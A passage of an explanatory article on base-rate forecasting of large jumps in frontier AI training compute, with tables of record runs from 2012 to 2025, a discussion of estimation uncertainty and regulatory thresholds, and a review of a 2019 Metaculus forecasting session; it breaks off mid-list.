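# Outside-View Forecasts of Large Jumps in Frontier AI Training Compute

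## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An outside-view forecast of AI training compute is an estimate of how likely the compute used in the largest AI training run is to grow by a given factor within a given time, based on how often that happened in the past. A typical question is whether it will grow at least tenfold in the next two years. That is a factor of about 3.2 a year, or a doubling roughly every seven months.

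A forecaster who takes the outside view starts with how often such jumps have happened. She lists the largest runs of past years, counts the two-year stretches in which the largest run grew at least tenfold, and divides by the number of stretches she looked at. Another way to answer the question is to study causes such as chip orders, power contracts, and the budgets of the few companies that could pay for such a run, but she leaves those aside at first. The counting takes an afternoon, but deciding what to count takes longer because nearly every word in the question can mean several things.

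### Measuring a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training as it works through examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication on numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of speed, and people often confuse the two. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros, for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.

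Older work uses the petaflop/s-day, the unit in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early and influential analysis of how training runs grow. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs close to one petaflop per second on the 16-bit numbers typical of training, so a petaflop/s-day is about one H100 running at full speed for a day. Large runs reach only 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the main public database of AI models. At a third of peak speed, a 10^25 FLOP training run would take about 4,000 H100s three months.

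Developers often don't publish a figure for training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. They can count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, or they can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation. OpenAI used both methods for AlexNet and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Estimates for recent commercial models are much less certain. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if its 90 percent interval is within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" if within 10, and "Speculative" if within about 30. Its example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4, because the figure depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A factor of 30 either way would put GPT-4 anywhere from below 10^24 to above 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

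Training compute also excludes experiments and the computing that users consume once a model is on sale. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Single runs are still worth tracking because, as OpenAI argued in 2018, compute per model is more likely than other available measures to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

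A record run is a training run that used more compute than any publicly known run before it. A company's newest model may not come from a record run. For example, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*).

"Frontier models" is a looser term for models that ranked near the top in training compute when they were released. The cut-off varies even within one organisation. Epoch AI's *AI Models* uses the top 10 at release, though an earlier version of the page used the top 5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still uses the top 5 for language models. A growth figure for "frontier compute" is therefore hard to interpret unless its source states the cut-off. The question about the largest run concerns only the top-ranked model.

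### Who wants to know

Regulators have the most direct use for an answer, because several laws start to apply at a fixed amount of compute. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A US export rule of January 2025 also used 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

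As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both as 90 percent intervals. The EU's 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, but the rules attached to it became enforceable only in August 2026, so the largest training runs had three years to grow in the meantime. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The debate has since reached Washington, where David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in late November 2026 to a proposed 10^25 threshold. EconoTimes'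 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* places that threshold about 100 times below the level of leading models.

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the largest run so far, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast. Developers would then have to guess the size of the next record run to know whether the law will cover a model they are planning.

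People preparing for more capable systems also ask this question, because tests and safeguards take time to build and a much larger training run is one of the few signs of a stronger model that outsiders can look for in advance. The sign is imperfect because better algorithms and data also improve models.

### The outside view and where it came from

The method comes from psychological research on why plans run late. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes the sales of novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mostly on singular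 information, even when they have little of it, and that neglecting distributional information is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

The report uses the terms "internal approach" and "external approach". The internal approach, now usually called the inside view, is forecasting from the causes and details of the present case. The external approach, or outside view, is forecasting from how often similar cases turned out a certain way. Dan Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with the two newer terms in about 1993.

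The standard illustration is a forecasting mistake by Kahneman's own team. In the 1970s he led a group writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, after about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others, said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could not recall any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team continued anyway, the book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

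The point of the story is that Fox knew both sets of facts but had not connected them. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this one case a fluke that proves nothing about the method. Applying the story to training compute requires further care. The bias in the story has a known direction because planners overlook the many small things that can go wrong. A forecaster estimating the growth of other companies' training runs is not planning her own project, and her inside view could as easily be too low as too high.

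The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast, and the base rate is the fraction of those cases in which the event happened. A commuter whose train ran late on 6 of the last 40 workdays has a base rate of 15 percent for tomorrow. If snow is expected, she may prefer the narrower class of snowy workdays, but it may contain only two cases.

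The base rate is meant as a starting point, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for adjusting it. The forecast starts at the average of the class and moves part of the way towards the intuitive estimate, in proportion to how predictable such outcomes are. Suppose books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and the correlation between such guesses and actual sales is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

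One piece of their advice matters a great deal for compute. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by how far they went over budget, as a percentage. Changing the unit can create a usable reference class where none seemed to exist. Training runs in 2013 and 2025 differ too much in absolute size to pool, but "the record grew by a factor of ten" can describe either year.

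### Four choices in every forecast

Let R(t) be the training compute of the largest publicly known run up to date t. A window is a stretch of time of fixed length w, and it contains a jump if the record grows by at least a chosen factor k within it:

R(t + w) / R(t) ≥ k

The base rate is the number of windows that contain a jump, divided by the number of windows examined. In an invented example, the record stands at 1, 3, 20, 25 and 300 units in five successive years. This gives three two-year windows: 1 to 20, 3 to 25, and 20 to 300. Two of them contain a tenfold jump, so the base rate is two in three. The same record gives different base rates if the forecaster chooses a different window length, threshold or starting year. With one-year windows, the base rate drops to one in four. With two-year windows, it is three in three at a threshold of 2x and zero at 32x. Dropping the first year and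 keeping the original settings gives one in two.

**Which systems count.** The forecaster can follow the single largest run or an average of the top 5 or 10, and has to decide whether to mix kinds of system. OpenAI's 2018 chart included both image classifiers and AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go, but only covered well-known results with enough published detail to estimate their training compute. Leaving out every run with a doubtful figure would make the data cleaner but remove many of the largest runs.

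A question about the next two years calls for two-year windows, unless there is a stated reason to use another length. Longer windows are less affected by exactly when a big model appeared, but fewer of them fit into a short history. The fourteen years from 2012 to 2026 contain only seven non-overlapping two-year windows.

Common thresholds for a large jump are 2x, 10x and 32x (five doublings). Measurement error matters most at the lowest threshold, because a doubling is smaller than the error margin Epoch AI allows on even its "Confident" estimates. An apparent 2x jump between two runs may therefore reflect only estimation error.

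To choose which years to draw windows from, the forecaster has to judge where a regime begins, meaning a period in which the same forces drive compute growth and its rate stays roughly stable. When OpenAI extended its data back to 1959, it saw two eras, with much slower growth before about 2012. Kahneman and Tversky described the same difficulty in choosing a reference class for a book. The class of all hardcover novels is large, but its members may have little in common. The author's previous books are more similar to the new one, but there may be too few of them to show the full range of outcomes. Participants in a 2019 workshop who counted windows of compute growth had at most seven years of the fast era to draw on. A forecaster at the end of 2026 has twice that, and has to decide whether the early years still belong in the class.

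## The largest training runs, 2012 to 2026

Forecasting from past jumps in training compute requires a list of record runs. The fullest source for such a list is Epoch AI's table of hundreds of models from 1950 to September 2025, which gives each model's release date, developer and, where available, estimated training compute. Since 2012, eighteen neural networks have each used at least 10 percent more training compute than any earlier one. All figures below are from Epoch AI except the one for AlphaGo Zero, which is a 2018 figure from OpenAI.

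| Record run | Developer | Date | Estimated FLOP | Factor over previous record | Months since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised feature learner (images) | Google | Jul 2012 | 6.0 × 10^17 | – | – |
| DistBelief NNLM (language) | Google | Jan 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 4.3 | 6 |
| SPPNet (images) | Microsoft and others | Jun 2014 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 1.3 | 17 |
| VGG16 (images) | University of Oxford | Sep 2014 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3.5 | 3 |
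| Seq2Seq LSTM (translation) | Google | Sep 2014 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 4.7 | under 1 |
| AlphaGo Fan (Go) | DeepMind | Oct 2015 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.8 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go) | DeepMind | Jan 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 5.0 | 4 |
| GNMT (translation) | Google | Sep 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3.5 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | DeepMind | Oct 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 24 | 13 |
| GPT-3 (language) | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.9 | 31 |
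| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (language) | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (language) | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.3 | 2 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (language) | Baidu | Dec 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 2 |
| PaLM (language) | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (language, images) | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (language, images) | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 9 |
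| Grok 3 (language) | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Grok 4 (language) | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 5 |

AlexNet, where most histories of this subject start, is not on the list because Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly below that of the Google network released a few months earlier. The difference is much smaller than the likely error in either estimate, so the record in 2012 was about 5 × 10^17 FLOP whichever was larger. The list would start higher if it included every kind of system, because Google used 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in 2007 to train a language model that counted word sequences.

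Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN, from September 2021, at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which would make it the record by a factor of five. But Google built FLAN by further training a language model from its LaMDA project, and Epoch AI lists LaMDA at 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The two figures can hardly both be right. If the higher figure is right, the record at the end of 2021 was twice the value in the table, and PaLM barely raised it.

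### How outsiders estimate a run

Researchers prefer to count operations when the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. Running a piece of text through a language model takes about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in the model), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. This gives a rule of thumb:

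training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. Epoch AI gives a more detailed calculation for the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. One pass through the model takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token. Multiplying by three, by 25,000 tokens per step and by 300,000 steps gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The full table lists 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP for the same model.

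If the developer has described only its hardware, researchers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the utilisation rate. OpenAI said that it trained Image GPT, a 2020 image generator, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilisation, that makes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Another researcher, Lyzhov, used the same statement with a slightly lower chip speed and got 6.5 × 10^21. When the disclosure is good, independent estimates agree to within a few tens of percent.

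Developers of the largest models now disclose much less. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, explains the confidence labels given to estimates. A technical paper saying that a company used 30,000 H100s for 45 days would support a "Confident" estimate. An estimate based on a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast is "Likely", and a guess from models of similar ability is "Speculative".

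When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can also estimate its training compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding known compute values and predicting them, and the predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The prediction for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which spend extra computation when answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

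The steps between records are less certain than the records themselves. Suppose each of two estimates has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, and that their errors are independent and roughly log-normal. The ratio between them then has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of about 4.7 (3 raised to the power √2) of the true ratio. Only five of the 17 steps in the table are larger than that: AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero, GPT-4 and Grok 3. Several of the underlying estimates are also less certain than "Confident". Epoch AI marks GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as low-precision in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the 2.4x step between them could easily be due to estimation error.

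Estimates of growth over many years are much more reliable than estimates of a single jump. An estimate that is too high inflates the step before it and shrinks the step after it by the same factor, so only errors in the first and last estimates affect total growth. Record training compute grew about 830-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and a 3x error at each end would change that figure by at most 9x, which is small by comparison.

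### AlphaStar, from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24

The usual error bands assume that the researcher has read the disclosure correctly, but some disclosures are ambiguous, such as DeepMind's for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a league of agents, separate versions of the player that improved by playing one another. In January 2019 the company said that each agent used 16 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and that the league ran for 14 days. The total compute also depends on how many agents trained at the same time. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, could not find out that number and guessed only "big" and "a lot".

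An early forum calculation assumed 600 agents by the end, with each TPU performing 420 trillion operations per second, and halved the total because the league had started small:

600 agents × 16 TPUs × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 14 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That was fifteen times AlphaGo Zero's compute, and it put AlphaStar roughly on the trend that OpenAI had described in 2018. Lyzhov, who tested that trend in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), thought the calculation misread DeepMind. New agents in the league far outplayed the old ones, which suggested that the old ones had stopped learning and remained only as opponents. If so, the 600 agents were successive versions, and only a few trained at once. Lyzhov instead used the numbers in DeepMind's later *Nature* paper, which were 12 agents with 32 TPUs each, for 44 days, at 33 percent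 utilisation, and got 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader then pointed out that 420 trillion operations per second is the speed of a board with several chips, and put the total at 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI's table now lists 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and 384 chips, which matches 12 agents with 32 chips each.

The estimates of AlphaStar's training compute differ by a factor of 40, and almost none of the difference comes from utilisation. It comes from disagreement over how many agents were learning at once, a confusion between chips and boards, and DeepMind's having trained two versions of AlphaStar, the second with more compute according to Lyzhov. At 2.4 × 10^24, AlphaStar would have held the record from January 2019 until PaLM narrowly passed it in April 2022, and GPT-3 would not appear in the table. At any of the lower estimates except Lyzhov's first, AlphaStar never held the record.

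### Counting what a system does to produce its own data

AlphaGo Zero's figure depends on whether it includes the compute used to produce its training games. The system learned Go by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of its own actions, in this case games against itself. Producing the games takes far more compute than learning from them. Its successor, AlphaZero, ran its network 800 times to choose each move, and a game lasted about 200 moves, so each game took about 160,000 runs.

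OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also put AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master above 10^23 FLOP, and said that both used more than ten times the compute of any system before them. The full table now lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure, without giving a reason. The new figure most likely leaves out self-play, which would account for a gap of roughly this size.

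The table uses OpenAI's figure, which includes the compute DeepMind used for self-play. There is a case for the lower number, which leaves it out, because self-play replaces data that language-model developers get for free, and nobody counts the effort of writing that data as training compute. But DeepMind needed chips to run self-play, and did so to train one system, so a forecast of how much compute companies will put into one run should include it.

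Language models now raise the same question. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires the model to generate many attempted solutions. A developer can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

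### Runs that are missing or late

The record covers only publicly known runs, so a developer that discloses nothing about its hardware can hold the true record without appearing in the table. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, eight of which have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI named another 22 models that might belong on the list. xAI has disclosed enough about its chips and training times for Epoch AI to rate the estimate for Grok 3 as high-precision. xAI may hold the last two places in the table partly because it discloses more than Google does.

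Even the published figures have been revised. The mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. A few months later, the full table put them at 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26, respectively. Compared with the older figure for Grok 3, Grok 4 was hardly a new record.

Dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that a model enters the database only when its developer announces it, some time after the training run. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If the table went by the end of training, the largest step of the past five years would move from 2023 to 2022. The shift would have little effect on a ten-year trend but a large one on a count of one-year windows. Epoch AI thought it likely that the largest models at any given time become publicly known, but it wrote that in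 May 2025, before going a year and a half without publishing a larger estimate.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

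Epoch AI's explanation depends on the difference between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, in which it practises particular tasks and learns from feedback. Until about 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made additional post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 might have taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and that with the new techniques $20 million and $2 million would give the same performance.

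Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to combine GPT-4.5's scale with the new post-training techniques. Post-training needs many experiments, which run slower and cost more on a large model, and it needs specially prepared data that OpenAI did not have at that scale. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and had seen this as "a big disaster".

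Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute, and further growth would then have to raise the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

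The record for training compute and AI ability had previously risen together, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the record rose 24-fold. Forecasters should therefore be careful about inferring AI ability from a forecast of the record, and they can't infer much about the record from how good the newest model is.

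### Estimates for 2026

Evidence for 2026 is sparse. An Epoch AI summary page that links to survey data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A forum estimate puts a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly at the same scale. According to a news report on David Sacks's objection to a 10^25 FLOP threshold, that threshold is 100 times below the leading models, which would also put them near 10^27.

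A record of 1.3 × 10^27 would be 2.6 times Grok 4, a modest step compared with the others in the table. The figure is also a guess, and if Epoch AI's "Speculative" label applies, the true value could be anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^28. It is sensible to run a forecast with both values for 2026 and see whether the result changes.

### The record at the end of each year

One value per year makes the windows easier to count. The right-hand column uses Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, which changes the year-end record only for 2017, 2018 and 2019.

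| End of | Record run | FLOP | Growth over the year | FLOP with the lower AlphaGo Zero figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Unsupervised feature learner | 6.0 × 10^17 | – | same |
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | 2.6 × 10^18 | 4.3x | same |
| 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | 5.6 × 10^19 | 22x | same |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.8x | same |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10^21 | 17x | same |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 | 24x | 6.6 × 10^21 (GNMT) |
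| 2018 | AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 | none | 8.7 × 10^21 (ResNeXt-101) |
| 2019 | AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 | none | 1.1 × 10^23 (AlphaStar) |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.9x | same |
| 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.2x | same |
| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5x | same |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 20x | same |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | none | same |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10x | same |
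| 2026 | Grok 4, or Claude Mythos 5 | 5.0 × 10^26, or 1.3 × 10^27 | none, or 2.6x | same |

The record for training compute has risen in large steps, with long stretches of little or no growth between them. From October 2017 to August 2021 it rose only 2.3-fold, and it did not rise at all in the 14 months between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3. Four steps (AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Zero, GPT-4 and Grok 3) together raised it nearly 10,000-fold, which is about 45 percent of the whole period's growth on a logarithmic scale.

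The record's longest period of little growth lasted roughly three years under either estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, but its dates depend on the estimate. With Epoch AI's lower figure, it starts a year earlier, at GNMT in September 2016, and the record rises by only about a third before September 2019. AlphaStar then raises it to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute kept growing elsewhere in the field while the record stalled. OpenAI's language models went from 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in June 2018 to 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in May 2020, a factor of 17,000 in two years. Nearly all of that growth happened below the record because the language models started so far behind AlphaGo Zero. Go systems had raised the record but did not go on to raise it further, and language models needed time to catch up. A forecaster who tracked only the record would have missed this growth.

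Lyzhov made a similar mistake in 2021, concluding that OpenAI's trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov had counted less than one doubling of the largest run in the three years to 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. The count was fair, and returning to the trend seemed unlikely at the time, since it would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. But PaLM reached 8 times GPT-3's compute about a year after Lyzhov wrote, and GPT-4 reached 68 times within about two years.

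By published estimates, Grok 4 has held the record for training compute for 17 months, since July 2025. This could be a real pause like the one that followed AlphaGo Zero, or the companies with the largest runs may have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to estimate them.

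## Counting past windows: a 2019 forecast and what followed

In spring 2019, a small group of forecasters who met through Metaculus, a website that combines people's probabilities for future events into a group forecast, applied the counting method to training compute. Their questions ran until 2024, so enough time has passed to compare their count with what companies did.

### Three questions about slow growth

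Metaculus had held online sessions for members of its AI forecasting site since February 2019, modelled on the team meetings of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme. *Weekly forecasting sessions* (Metaculus, 2019) describes those meetings as one of the project's main ways of improving performance, along with training forecasters and combining their estimates.

The group worked on three questions. The first was whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year interval in which the compute used in the largest training run did not double. The other two replaced doubling with growth of 8x and 32x. A run's compute included only the operations used to train that particular system, not the experiments used to choose its design, and a run counted from its first public announcement.

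A yes means that growth was slow at some point. A two-year window counts as a failure if the record grows by less than the threshold within it, and the forecasters had to estimate the chance of at least one failure before 2024. If the record does not double in a window, it does not grow 32x either, so a consistent forecaster gives the 32x question the highest probability and the 2x question the lowest.

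In 2019 there was good reason to expect fast growth. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) repeats these figures without having checked them. Doubling every 3.5 months gives growth of 2^(24/3.5), or about 116x, in two years. If growth had been perfectly smooth at that rate, every two-year window would have exceeded even the 32x threshold.

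The participants also believed that the pace was holding. They put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,800 petaflop/s-days and that of AlphaStar, which DeepMind announced about fifteen months later, at 10,000 to 25,000, which looked like roughly another year of tenfold growth. Most later estimates put AlphaStar at or below AlphaGo Zero's level. If those are right, the record had not moved for a year and a half when the group met.

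### The count

The session took about an hour. Participants spent the first few minutes listing ambiguities in the questions, then wrote down a probability or a range, spent half an hour on arguments, discussed the most popular ones and revised their figures. They separated outside views from inside views in their notes.

For the outside view, which took only a few lines, the participants counted five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. These must be the periods starting in each year from 2012 to 2016, so each overlaps the next by a year. The largest training run at least doubled in four of the periods and grew at least tenfold in three. It grew 32x in either one or two, and whoever did the counting leaned towards one.

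Those fractions give failure rates of 20 percent at 2x, 40 percent at 10x, and 60 or 80 percent at 32x. The questions used 8x where the count used 10x. An 8x rise is easier to achieve, so its failure rate could be a little below 40 percent.

There is no record of where each window began or how the values were read off OpenAI's chart, and current figures do not reproduce the count. Using year-end records from Epoch AI's table and OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the compute record grew 93x, 146x, 118x, 421x and 24x over the two-year windows starting in each year from 2012 to 2016. All five windows pass 2x and 10x, and four pass 32x. Differences in the data explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's chart had only about 15 systems, but probably not all of it.

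### From one window to any window

A failure rate for one window does not answer the question that Metaculus had set, because several windows fit into the years before 2024 and a failure in any of them would be enough for a yes. Suppose that each window fails with probability f, and that one window's outcome has no bearing on another's. All n windows succeed with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

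P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The session took place about four years and nine months before the end of 2023, which left time for two separate two-year windows. At the 2x threshold, each window has a 0.8 probability of success, so the probability that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of at least one failure is 36 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for the other thresholds, beside the single figures that participants gave.

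| Threshold | Windows that reached it, by the 2019 count | Failure rate for one window | At least one failure in two windows | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 of 5 | 20% | 36% | 10–30% |
| 8x | 3 of 5 (counted at 10x) | 40% | 64% | 40–60% |
| 32x | 1 or 2 of 5 | 60–80% | 84–96% | 60–90% |

Another participant gave ranges of 30 to 65 percent at 2x, 60 to 85 percent at 8x and 70 to 92 percent at 32x. They expected the trend to slow and would have changed their mind if large AI experiments had started to earn a lot of money.

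The median opening estimates were 20, 50 and 80 percent. All three are below what the group's own count implies for two windows, and the 2x estimate equals the failure rate for a single window. The participants may not have adjusted for the number of windows, or they may have adjusted and then lowered the result because they thought growth was still tenfold a year. The median is closest to the formula's figure at 32x, where the formula gives 84 percent (if two windows had a 32x rise), four points higher. At 2x, the formula gives nearly double the median.

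The 36 percent figure is rough. Any two-year stretch could settle the question, so counting only two separate windows misses some chances for a failure. Adding the middle window, from spring 2020 to spring 2022, would raise the chance of at least one failure to 49 percent if all three were independent. But the middle window shares a year with each of its neighbours, so the chance for three windows lies between 36 and 49 percent.

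Bunching has the opposite effect. When one cause slows growth for several years, the failures cluster, so a five-year period tends to contain either several or none. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives for the same average failure rate. In the extreme case where the two separate windows always succeed or fail together, the chance falls back to 20 percent.

One participant saw the difficulty and asked whether the relevant fraction was the share of five-year periods that contain a two-year period without a jump. That is the right reference class because it matches the question directly. It also needs no assumption about independence, since any past bunching is already part of the count. But in 2019 there were almost no cases to count. The record from 2012 to 2018 contains only two five-year periods that start at the end of a year, 2012 to 2017 and 2013 to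 2018, and they share four years.

Other participants based their forecasts on the causes of growth. One made a simple guess that computing per dollar and spending on the largest runs would each double every year, so training compute would grow 4x a year and 16x in two years. Because 16x lies between 8x and 32x, this participant put the probability of failure below 50 percent at 8x and above 50 percent at 32x, choosing 40 and 60 percent. Another pointed out that avoiding a 32x failure for five years would take about two and a half 32x rises in a row, or growth of about 5,800x, which would make the last run enormously expensive.

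People who wrote questions for the Metaculus AI site later used the 32x version as an example of a weak question, because a forecaster could answer it by studying how often anyone runs a very large experiment, without considering the forces behind the trend, such as chip prices. That is a fair complaint about the question as a test of understanding, but anyone forecasting when the next very large run will arrive also needs to know how often companies attempt one.

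### Counting projects instead of windows

The group also had a forecast that started from how often large projects appear. A Metaculus user made it while answering a related question about the largest amount of compute that any published system would have used by July 2020. The user's argument had four steps.

1. OpenAI's chart had about 15 notable projects in seven years. At that rate, about 2.7 would appear in the 15 months that remained.
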